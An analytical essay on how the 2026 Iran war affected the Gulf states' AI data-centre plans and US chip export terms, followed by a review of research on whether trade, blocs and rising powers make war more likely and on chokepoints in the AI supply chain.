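*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), an analysis for the Middle East Institute think tank in Washington, describes the Gulf's build-up of computing infrastructure as the largest outside the United States and China. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of data centres for AI, measured by the electrical power they can draw. Soliman puts the price of one gigawatt at $30–50 billion, so the plans would cost $240–500 billion in total. MGX's record fund would cover between 1 and 1.6 gigawatts.

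Little of this capacity exists yet. The UAE's main AI campus is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, but the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent, were due only in the last quarter of 2026. Power could also become a constraint, since the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

The location of a data centre is also a poor guide to who controls the compute inside it. Yurieva points out that foreign companies own much of the AI infrastructure under construction in Europe, so this problem is not limited to the Gulf. A government can inspect, tax or shut down a building on its territory. But if an American company rents the building and runs American models there, counting gigawatts overstates the AI capacity the government has gained.

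Chips are harder to buy than buildings because the seller's government can block the sale. According to CSIS, Nvidia, the American company whose processors most builders of large AI projects want, was supplying up to 600,000 of them through a partnership with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The US government must approve those sales, and it restricts sales to China much more tightly.

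Frontier models have proved the hardest to buy. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told the German broadcaster DW that the region is still mainly a consumer of AI because it relies on foreign models and researchers. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) also reports that researchers called the results of Jais, an Arabic model from the UAE, "surprisingly poor", and that others said the developers of K2 Think, an Emirati reasoning model, had overstated its performance. This is weak evidence about either model, since the critics of Jais were anonymous and DW gives no test scores. Emirati companies' choices are better evidence. The state oil company ADNOC already had its own 70-billion-parameter language model, trained on fifty years of company data. It nevertheless announced in November 2026 that it would use software from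 the American company OpenAI to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

China is the clear exception outside the West. Its developers build capable models and publish the parameters of some of them, which gives other countries an alternative to American systems. *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*, an article from the US-funded Arabic news outlet Alhurra, describes models such as DeepSeek as equal to American ones in many applications and considerably cheaper. But it compares them with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which date from 2024. A Chinese model could match both and still be well behind the best American models of late 2026. For a hospital or a tax office, a cheap model that matches those of two years ago may be good enough. Being behind matters more for the most dangerous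 capabilities, which tend to appear first in the newest models.

### The terms on which the Gulf gets American chips

The UAE tried to work with both the United States and China on AI, but Washington objected. The UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023, according to DW, which cites the International Institute for Strategic Studies. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a partnership and a plan for the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE would get Nvidia chips and other advanced US technology. In return, it agreed to avoid AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres built by Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

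G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the campus project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and other US companies. Fattah and colleagues say the project has reportedly dropped the Stargate name. In Saudi Arabia, Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts eventually. According to Alhurra, the United States has approved exports of advanced chips to Humain on condition that it meets strict security and reporting requirements.

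On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its export rules for the UAE but not for Saudi Arabia. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries. Its government agencies and companies on an approved list can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence, but other buyers still need one. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, and the usual bans on dangerous end uses still apply. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names eight approved American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

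G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 are also on the list, but only for 270 days. To keep their approval, they must either become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to Washington again. Either way, G42's chip supply depends on the US, which leaves the UAE less independent than its spending might suggest.

The Commerce Department also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had earlier paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. US Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the easing and called on the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security. To justify the easing, the department cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including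 its help in a recent operation, and the country's controls against the diversion of sensitive goods.

The UAE's break with China covers AI but not investment in general. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42, still invests in China and participates in a joint UAE–China investment fund, according to Alhurra. June Park, a researcher at Singapore Management University, told Alhurra that this is a hedging strategy, in which the UAE keeps useful ties with rival powers instead of joining one side. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the opposite in May 2026: "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying". Both descriptions can be accurate, since the ambassador was talking about technology and Park about the country's wider relations. The United States has more leverage over chips than over Gulf investments, which would explain why the UAE has sided with it on AI while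 keeping money in China.

### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

The war began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In early March it hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, as do most other reports, but Soliman mentions only two in total.

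Kahn writes that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. That is doubtful, because Soliman says Russia and Ukraine had treated each other's data centres as strategic targets from the start of their war. Soliman makes the narrower claim that military action had never before disrupted the services of a major American technology company.

An Iranian news agency said that Iran hit the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work, including Anthropic's model Claude, on AWS, but Kahn found no evidence on whether the strikes affected that work. CSIS is less cautious and says that the systems hosting Gulf banks were also processing targeting data for US operations. If so, Gulf customers were sharing infrastructure with a military target, probably without knowing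 it.

Iran then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including facilities of AWS, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. In April its armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE and showing the site on a map, near an air base that hosts American troops. Satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, after Iran said it had struck them with missiles.

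These attacks show that the Gulf's new AI wealth is exposed, but they don't show that it caused the war. The United States and Israel struck first, and Iran also hit ports, airports, energy plants and cities that had nothing to do with AI. At most, the data centres influenced which targets Iran chose once the fighting started. Even that influence is hard to isolate, because the UAE differed from its neighbours in other ways. CSIS notes that the UAE had formal relations with Israel and close links with Israeli intelligence, while Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had kept more distance, suffered less. The war is therefore weak evidence on whether rising economic powers make conflict more likely.

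### The closure of Hormuz

Iran also declared the Strait of Hormuz closed to "hostile" shipping when the war began. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade normally passes through this narrow exit from the Gulf. CSIS estimates that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait together lost 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity. The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reports that oil rose from about $72 a barrel to a peak of nearly $120. Gulf producers gained little from the higher price of oil they could not ship. The closure therefore threatened the income that pays for AI projects, and DW reports that it delayed deliveries of computer hardware.

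An interim peace deal between the United States and Iran took effect on 18 June, and tankers began sailing through the Strait of Hormuz again, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). By 8 July the ceasefire was close to collapse, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*. Neither side had moved much by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Iran insisted that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, while American officials said that shipping lanes were open and safe.

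It is unclear how many ships are passing through the Strait of Hormuz. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a tracker that counted 5.4 crossings a day in late November, about 6 per cent of the normal level. But the US military says it has escorted more than 4,000 commercial ships through in recent months. The tracker counts only ships that broadcast their position, so it may miss those that switch off their transmitters to avoid attack.

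### What happened to the projects

Construction in the UAE continued. Khazna, the developer of the Abu Dhabi campus, said in September that it was on schedule to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of the year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive of a state AI company as saying in October that work had "never stopped", though both the executive and Khazna have an interest in sounding confident.

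Plans for the other 4 gigawatts seem to have changed. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters officials were revising it, and four of them said the single 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering underground buildings, mountain sites for military data, and missile and drone interceptors. G42 said work was going ahead as planned but that the details were under continuous review.

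The war has made some companies cautious but has not caused a general flight of capital. Pure Data Center Group temporarily paused its investment decisions in the Middle East, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the region. But Amazon itself agreed to provide up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Brookfield, an asset manager, confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. MGX closed its $49 billion fund in July, during the war, and in September Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Some of these commitments are small compared with pre-war plans.

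Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that features such as walls and server protection would raise the cost of a data centre by 5 to 7 per cent. That estimate excludes air defences, higher insurance premiums, and the extra power lines and cables that scattered sites would need.

### Does the case for Gulf AI survive?

In CSIS's view, the most damaging effects may be strategic and psychological. Gulf governments had invested in the United States and aligned with it partly for protection, and some of their advisers now ask whether this made them targets. Farsakh expects them to seek more independence from Washington while keeping their economic ties, much as Qatar and Kuwait already do. He doesn't expect them to abandon technology investment. The Next Web quotes Aalok Mehta, also of CSIS, saying the war had "shattered the illusion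 of long-term stability in the Gulf". The article predicts that future data centres there will probably take longer to build and cost more.

Soliman thinks the case for Gulf AI survives because the region still has capital, energy and a good location. Sovereign wealth funds can wait decades for a return, so a few strikes should not deter them. Industrial electricity cost about $0.11 per kilowatt-hour before the war, compared with $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. The Gulf is also close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the east coast of the United States.

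Soliman's argument about capital is the best supported, since Gulf investors kept spending during the war. His argument from location is weaker because a chatbot often needs several seconds to write an answer, so few users would notice a delay of a tenth of a second, though it matters more for live speech. The undersea cables that carry this traffic also run through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, which have both become dangerous.

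He also argues that data centres can be defended. By 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 95 per cent of them hit nothing. But 403 did hit something, and an attacker can disable a data centre without destroying its servers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that losing some cooling units can take a data centre fully offline. A defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks may be good enough for a city but still leave a data centre with outages that its customers won't accept.

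Gulf governments will keep building, according to both analyses, but it is less certain that foreign companies will rent what they build. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the largest projects could end up as expensive buildings with empty servers. Customers in the UAE may not be able to use all the capacity themselves. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If he is right, most of the other 4 gigawatts would need customers abroad.

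## Do blocs and new economic powers make war more likely?

Since 1945, countries that share a trade agreement have fought each other less often than countries that don't, although this may be partly because friendly governments sign more agreements. There is weaker evidence that agreements also make conflict with outsiders more likely. Wars between great powers are so rare that nobody can test properly whether blocs or rising powers cause them, and nuclear weapons have changed how much damage such a war could do since the last one was fought.

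### Why trade might prevent war, or bring it forward

Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that trade makes two nations dependent on each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Suppose two neighbours both claim an island worth $1 billion, and each gains $3 billion from their trade. A war would cost each of them more in lost trade than the island is worth, so both have good reason to compromise. If they gained only $50 million from trade, they would have much less to lose by fighting.

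The political scientist Dale Copeland pointed out in 1996 that leaders also care about the trade they expect in future. A country that relies on imported oil has a strong reason to stay at peace while it expects the oil to keep coming. If it expects its supplier to cut it off, the same reliance gives it a reason to fight before its reserves run out.

Japan in 1941 is the standard example. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until it cut off the supply that summer. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the oil embargo was a response to its occupation of southern Indochina. Copeland's theory therefore explains Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 better than it explains Japan's earlier expansion.

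If Copeland is right, the volume of trade between the United States and China is a poor guide to the risk of war, because a government may fear losing trade that is still flowing. In *An Era of Possibility*, a lecture at the IMF, Singapore's president Shanmugaratnam (2025) asks whether China will advance while remaining interdependent with other technology powers or by becoming self-reliant. He thinks separate systems of technology, finance and AI would make the world much more dangerous. Copeland's theory suggests the move towards separation could be riskier than separation itself. A country that still needs foreign chips and expects to lose access to them has a motive to act quickly. Once it could make its own, that motive would disappear, but the country would also have less to lose from a war.

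### Rising powers, absent leaders and the number of rivals

A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued in *The War Ledger* (1980) that a great-power war is most likely when a rising country that dislikes the existing order catches up with the country that leads that order. A much weaker challenger waits because it would expect to lose, but once the two are roughly equal, both can hope to win.

The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and supporters of the theory usually explain this by saying that the Americans were fairly content with the order Britain had built. Germany was not, and fought Britain twice. This explanation becomes circular if historians judge a rising power to have been dissatisfied because it went to war. Organski and Kugler also had only a handful of major wars to study.

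Organski and Kugler measured power mainly by total output, and it is unclear whether China is catching up with the United States by that measure. At purchasing power parity it has already overtaken the United States, but at market exchange rates it has fallen further behind since 2020. The most dangerous moment might therefore have passed or still be some way off. The theory does not apply to the Gulf states, which are rich but too small to challenge a great power.

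The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that an open world economy needs a leader, one country that keeps its market open in a slump, lends abroad when others stop, and supplies cash during a panic. In his account, the Great Depression was so severe because Britain could no longer do these things and the United States was not yet willing to. Shanmugaratnam warns that the world could fall into this "Kindleberger Trap" again as the United States stops defending open markets. He expects the move to a multipolar world to be slow and messy.

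Kindleberger's theory is about depressions, so it only predicts war if depressions also bring aggressive governments to power, as arguably happened in Germany. The theory also fits poorly with 2025, when trade kept growing despite much higher US tariffs. Other countries may be able to keep markets open among themselves, in line with the political scientist Robert Keohane's argument in the 1980s that international institutions can outlast the power that built them.

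The number of great powers might also affect the risk of war. Kenneth Waltz argued in the 1960s that two powers are safer than several because each knows who its main rival is and watches it closely. With several powers, a government may misjudge who will join a war. In 1914 Germany followed its ally Austria-Hungary into a war that grew far beyond the original quarrel with Serbia. In the late 1930s, by contrast, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Hitler.

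Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view in 1964. Two powers have only one relationship, so everything depends on it, whereas five powers have ten. Two countries that quarrel over a border may need each other's help against a third. With five powers, each can also give any one rival only a quarter of its attention on average, which should slow arms races.

This disagreement is hard to settle from history. The only modern period with two dominant powers was the Cold War, and both had nuclear weapons, so either the number of powers or the weapons could explain why they did not fight each other. The number of powers can also differ from the number of blocs. Europe in 1914 had at least five great powers, but most of them belonged to one of two alliances, so it may have had the disadvantages of both many powers and two blocs.

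### What fifty years of disputes show about trade

Smaller conflicts are common enough to study statistically. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) distinguishes bilateral openness (how much two countries trade with each other relative to their output) from general openness (how much they trade with everyone else). India and Pakistan would lose more from a war with each other if they traded more with each other, but less if they traded more with the rest of the world, because each could then replace the other's goods more easily.

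In one model, two governments bargain over a dispute, and each knows its own strength better than its rival does. Each is tempted to win a larger concession by exaggerating how well it would do in a war. Talks can then fail even though both would be better off with peace. Talks are less likely to fail when both governments would lose a lot of trade in a war, because they then exaggerate less.

The argument holds only if war disrupts trade between the two sides more than their trade with other countries. Martin and colleagues tested this with a gravity equation and found that a conflict cut trade between the opponents by more than 35 per cent. That trade took about 17 years to return to normal, while the opponents' trade with other countries hardly changed.

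They then looked at nearly every pair of countries in each year from 1950 to 2000, a total of 223,788 observations. They counted displays of force, uses of force and wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. They estimated the chance of conflict with a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no events, and allowed for distance, past conflicts, alliances, UN votes and how democratic the two countries were. Since conflict also reduces trade, they used trade figures from four years earlier.

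Two countries had fewer disputes with each other if they traded more together, and more disputes if they traded more with other countries. To find the combined effect, Martin and colleagues calculated how likely a dispute would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The table gives their results for pairs of countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

| Trade levels assumed | Average chance of a dispute in 2000 |
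|---|---|
| Actual levels in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Bilateral openness as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| General openness as in 1970 | 3.41% |
| Both as in 1970 | 3.67% |

Thirty years of growing trade raised the chance of a dispute between neighbours by about a fifth, from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effect was extremely small. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart, so these results are much more relevant to disputes between neighbours than to a war between the two largest powers.

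The result for general openness held in almost every check, but the result for bilateral openness was less reliable. The peaceful effect of bilateral trade disappeared when Martin and colleagues followed the same pairs of countries over time, which removes the influence of lasting features such as an old hatred. They attribute the disappearance partly to poor trade records for countries in conflict.

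The effect returned when Martin and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that changes trade but has no direct effect on conflict. One instrument was the tariff cuts that Europe offered to poorer countries from 1971. These cuts give a poor country more trade with the rest of the world for reasons that should have little to do with its quarrels at home. But to avoid biasing the test, they had to leave out the countries that granted such tariff cuts, including the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union. Their best test for reverse causation therefore does not directly cover disputes involving the United States.

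Other researchers have found instead that general openness to trade reduces conflict, according to the Cato Institute, a US think tank. This may be because companies prefer to trade with peaceful countries. If so, a country that goes to war loses some trade with other countries as well as with its opponent.

Modern supply chains could also change the result. Martin and colleagues assume that goods from different countries can partly replace one another. They acknowledge that general openness might reduce the risk of war where goods are complements, such as parts of the same product. A phone factory can't make up for missing chips by buying more screens. Much of the trade that now passes through connector economies is in complements.

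### Do trade agreements keep the peace among members?

Mansfield and Pevehouse think formal trade agreements affect the risk of conflict more than the amount of trade does. In *Trade Blocs, Trade Flows, and International Conflict* (2000), they studied military disputes since the Second World War and found that trade had little effect on disputes between countries without a shared trade agreement. Countries with an agreement had fewer disputes, and the number fell markedly as they traded more.

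They argue, much as Copeland does, that an agreement makes future trade more certain and so gives both sides more to lose. Ohio State University's *Trade Agreements Help Prevent Military Conflicts, Study Shows* (2000) reports on a companion study they wrote with David Bearce, covering agreements from 1950 to 1985. Members of the same agreement were 30 to 45 per cent less likely to have a military dispute. Members' disputes became wars in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for other countries.

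These differences are large, but governments choose their trade partners. France would be unlikely to sign a trade agreement with a country it expected to fight. The companion study controlled for alliances and types of government, which reduces this problem, but two governments may trust each other for reasons that aren't in any dataset.

The studies also differ on whether trade itself or a trade agreement reduces conflict. In Martin and colleagues' main estimate, belonging to the same free trade area made no clear difference to the risk of conflict after they controlled for trade. Mansfield and Pevehouse found almost the reverse, that trade made little difference unless the countries also had a trade agreement. Both findings support closer economic ties between neighbours, but only the second suggests that a treaty is necessary.

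The European Union is the best-known case of an agreement meant to prevent war. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to pool coal and steel production so that war between France and Germany would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The two countries have not fought since. But they also became democracies and military allies, faced a common Soviet threat and had American troops nearby, so we can't tell from this case how much of the peace came from economic integration.

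### Do agreements make conflict with outsiders more likely?

A trade agreement can hurt the countries it leaves out. If Germany removes its tariffs on Polish furniture but not on Turkish furniture, German shops will probably buy less from Turkey. *Insiders versus Outsiders* points out that excluded countries may see such an agreement as a threat, and that few researchers have studied whether this damages relations.

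*Regionalism and Conflict* (Hadjiyiannis, Heracleous and Tabakis, 2014) models this problem with three countries, A, B and C, each with its own good to export. A and B claim part of each other's territory and have already spent some of their resources on weapons. Each then decides whether to attack, and afterwards all three set their tariffs.

A's chance of winning is its share of the two countries' combined spending on weapons. If A spends 30 per cent of its resources on weapons and B spends 10 per cent, A wins three times out of four. The winner takes the disputed land, but both sides suffer damage and stop trading with each other. Without any trade agreement, war breaks out only if one side has armed much more heavily than the other, because the more heavily armed side then has a good chance of winning and more to gain.

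A trade agreement between countries A and B generally makes war between them less likely. Both gain from lower tariffs and get better terms in their trade with country C, so peace is worth more to them. Hadjiyiannis and colleagues call this "peace creation".

The effect of an agreement between A and C depends on its type. In a free trade area, members remove tariffs on each other's goods but set their own tariffs on outsiders. In the model, a free trade area makes both A and B more willing to fight. In a customs union, members also set common tariffs on outsiders, which raises the value of peace for A but lowers it for B. A becomes less likely to attack and B more likely, so the overall risk could rise or fall. Hadjiyiannis and colleagues call the greater risk of war with outsiders "peace diversion".

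The study tested the model on disputes between 1958 and 2000. The full dataset has 260,781 observations, but only 1,321 of them, about 0.5 per cent, involve disputes. The preferred estimate uses about half of the data because some countries lacked information on other factors.

In that estimate, two countries with a free trade agreement had odds of a dispute about 80 per cent lower than others, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 30 to 95 per cent. Customs unions had no clear effect on disputes between their members. This is odd because a customs union is a closer tie. It also conflicts with an earlier study by Vincent Vicard, cited by Hadjiyiannis and colleagues, which found that customs unions reduced conflict and free trade areas did not.

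The test for peace diversion was based on how much of two countries' trade with the rest of the world fell under trade agreements. When customs unions covered an extra 10 per cent of that trade, the odds of a dispute between the two countries rose by about 8 per cent. Free trade agreements with other countries had no clear effect, even though the model's prediction of more war is firmest for these agreements.

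The evidence of peace diversion also depends on the method. It disappeared in estimates that followed the same pairs of countries over time in the full dataset. It reappeared for both types of agreement in instrumental-variable estimates, where the instrument was the number of agreements that the two countries had signed with others five years earlier. That instrument is questionable, because countries that sign many agreements may simply be easier to get on with. The estimated effect is also implausibly large, since it implies that a free trade agreement reduces the chance of a dispute by more than the average chance of having one.

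*Regionalism and conflict* (Hadjiyiannis, Heracleous and Tabakis, 2016), the journal version of the working paper, reports robust evidence of both peace creation and peace diversion. The working paper's own results support peace creation much better than peace diversion.

### What this means for a world of blocs

If the world economy divided into two blocs, countries in the same bloc would trade more with each other and less with outsiders. Martin and colleagues' results suggest that both changes would reduce disputes within the bloc. Countries in different blocs would trade less with each other and more with their bloc partners, and the same results suggest that both changes would make disputes between the blocs more likely.

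Several studies using different methods found that closer economic ties went with less conflict, which is fairly good evidence that members of a bloc have fewer disputes with each other. The evidence is strongest for neighbouring countries, which have most of the disputes. But trade has recently become less regional, so conflict within regions may not fall much further for now.

The case for more disputes between blocs depends more on theory. The data on peace diversion are mixed, and the effects of trade that Martin and colleagues measured almost vanish over long distances. Their findings suggest that a split between India and Pakistan would be more worrying than one between the United States and Brazil. Yet most of the debate about blocs focuses on the United States and China, which are far apart. A quarrel over Taiwan might resemble a dispute between neighbours for China, but not for the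 United States.

Martin and colleagues also argue that global trade makes world wars less likely but local wars more likely. A country can replace one lost trading partner, but a war against many countries at once would leave it with few alternatives. They admit they cannot test this, because their data contain no world war. If they are right, a division into blocs could make a world war less economically harmful, since the blocs would already have stopped depending on each other.

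Connector economies weaken this argument, because trade through them would still make a war expensive for both blocs. But indirect trade may restrain governments less if leaders do not realise how much they depend on it.

### Did the trade blocs of the 1930s cause the Second World War?

People who warn about blocs usually cite the 1930s. In 1932 Britain put tariffs on most foreign goods and agreed trade preferences with its empire at a conference in Ottawa. Germany arranged to exchange manufactured goods for food and raw materials from south-eastern Europe. Japan tied its economy more closely to Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state from 1933 to 1944, believed that lasting peace required freer trade, and his view shaped the postwar trade rules.

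World trade fell in value by about two-thirds between 1929 and early 1933, partly because prices collapsed. The remaining trade shifted towards the blocs. The empire's share of British imports rose from under a third to about two-fifths over the decade, and by 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports.

Economic historians disagree about how much of this shift came from policy. Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin found in the 1990s that many members of the same bloc traded unusually heavily with each other before the blocs existed. Alan de Bromhead and colleagues later studied British imports in much more detail and concluded that trade policy explained most of the shift towards importing from the empire. Detailed data are better for this purpose because tariffs on wheat and cars affect different suppliers. Policy probably mattered a great deal, at least for Britain.

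It is harder to show that the blocs caused the war. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, before Britain adopted its general tariff. In the 1920s Hitler had already called for conquest in eastern Europe. After 1933 his government sought supplies from the Balkans partly because an enemy navy could not easily block them. In this case preparation for war helped create a bloc, so the close link between blocs and war does not show that the blocs came first.

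The blocs may still have made war more likely. Leaders in Germany and Japan complained that Britain and France had large empires while they lacked secure access to raw materials, and each new trade barrier made the complaint more believable. This fits Copeland's theory that governments act on the trade they expect to lose. But many countries that lost export markets in the 1930s, such as Denmark and Argentina, did not attack anyone, so lost trade could at most have been one cause among several.

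The 1930s also suggest that trade within a bloc may not keep its members at peace. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that Germany had gained power over its small trading partners because they needed its market much more than it needed theirs. Germany invaded Yugoslavia in 1941 even though Yugoslavia depended heavily on trade with it. The risk of losing trade may do little to deter a large country from attacking a smaller partner if the trade matters mainly to that partner.

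Comparisons over longer periods do not show a simple link between trade and peace either. Martin and colleagues plot trade and conflict from 1870 to 2001. Trade grew before 1914, but conflicts were frequent and the period ended in a world war. Between the wars, world trade and the frequency of conflict both fell. But this measure gives a border clash the same weight as the start of a world war, so it misses much of what made the 1930s dangerous.

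### Nuclear weapons and the lack of great-power wars

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945, unless one counts the fighting between Chinese and American troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Something may have made such wars less likely, or it could be luck. If wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out at random twice a century on average, the chance of an 81-year gap would be about 20 per cent. If one includes smaller wars between great powers and assumes four a century, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The long peace is therefore decent evidence of a change only if smaller wars are included.

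Nuclear deterrence is the most obvious candidate for such a change. A nuclear war could destroy both countries, and the loss of trade would hardly matter by comparison. If fear of nuclear war is what stops great powers from fighting each other, then dividing the world into trade blocs should make little difference to the risk of an all-out war between them.

Deterrence doesn't prevent every war, though. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir the next year. Each side may have expected the other to avoid a nuclear exchange, which made a smaller war possible. The United States and China could similarly clash at sea or over a blockade without either intending a larger war. Trade is more likely to matter before such a clash, when leaders are deciding whether a dispute is worth using force over. Once fighting starts, it could still escalate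 by mistake.

The studies of trade can't show how often that would happen. Nearly all their data come from the years after the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and most of the disputes involve countries without such weapons. Their results for neighbours such as Ecuador and Peru, which fought over their border in 1995, may not apply to two nuclear powers on opposite sides of an ocean.

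## How does economic division divide AI development?

The United States and China are each trying to build AI without depending on the other, but Chinese developers still use American chips where they can get them, and American manufacturers still need Chinese minerals. Both governments have used this dependence as leverage, which gives each a stronger reason to find other suppliers. As separate supplies grow, threatening to withhold chips becomes a less effective way to enforce rules on AI.

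### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponised interdependence" in a 2019 article. They argue that most of the traffic in many global networks passes through a few hubs, because new users tend to join where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what others do there (the "panopticon effect") and can also cut them off (the "chokepoint effect").

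SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, is a well-known example of a network that governments have used for surveillance and sanctions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records that showed who was paying whom. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran then struggled to collect payment for its oil. Iranian banks had no comparable alternative to SWIFT, whereas a country that can't buy wheat from one supplier can usually buy it from another.

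A state can use a hub on its territory this way only if its laws let officials demand records or order a company to refuse a customer. The power lasts only while targets find it harder to bypass the hub than to give in, so a state that uses the power often may push them into building a replacement.

### Chokepoints from minerals to models

Almost every stage of the AI supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control it that they can deny others access.

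| Stage | Who controls it | How governments have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China, which supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024 | China banned sales to the United States in December 2024 and has since suspended the ban |
| Chip-making machines | ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | The Netherlands, under US pressure, refuses to let China have them |
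| Chips | Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them | The United States has limited sales to China since 2022 |
| Cloud services | Data centres in any country that run on American chips | The United States has required licences for large rentals to Chinese companies since November 2026 |
| Models | A few American developers of frontier models | The United States barred foreigners from two models for 18 days in June 2026 |

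Some of these chokepoints are harder to get round than others. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it if they were willing to pay more. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* in November 2025, however, none of the new Western refining projects was expected to reach a useful scale within a year. ASML's machines took decades to develop and depend on specialised suppliers, so China will probably need much longer to replace them. But a mineral ban could do damage sooner, because a factory stops when its stock runs out, while chips that a company already owns keep working.

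Some of the chokepoints the United States uses belong to Dutch and Taiwanese companies. Its authority over those companies comes from the American parts and software in their products and from its alliances, which is partly why it has gathered friendly supplier countries into a group called Pax Silica.

### Chip controls and mineral controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, to hold back its AI development and its armed forces. In August 2023 China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chip makers and defence companies use. In December 2024 the Biden administration widened its controls on chip technology and equipment, and China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after President Trump announced his tariffs, China extended its export controls to seven rare earths, metals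 used in products such as powerful magnets, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

By October 2025 the US and China were both claiming authority over companies in other countries. The US Affiliates Rule would have extended export controls to foreign companies half-owned by firms on an American blacklist. China announced controls on any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. A German factory selling a $10,000 machine that contained $10 of Chinese rare earths would have needed permission from Beijing. Since licence applications normally name the buyer, China would also have learned a great deal about who was buying what, another example of the panopticon effect.

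Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and President Xi then met in South Korea, and in November 2025 China suspended its October rules for a year while the United States delayed the Affiliates Rule, as the law firm Clark Hill describes in *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to the US military.

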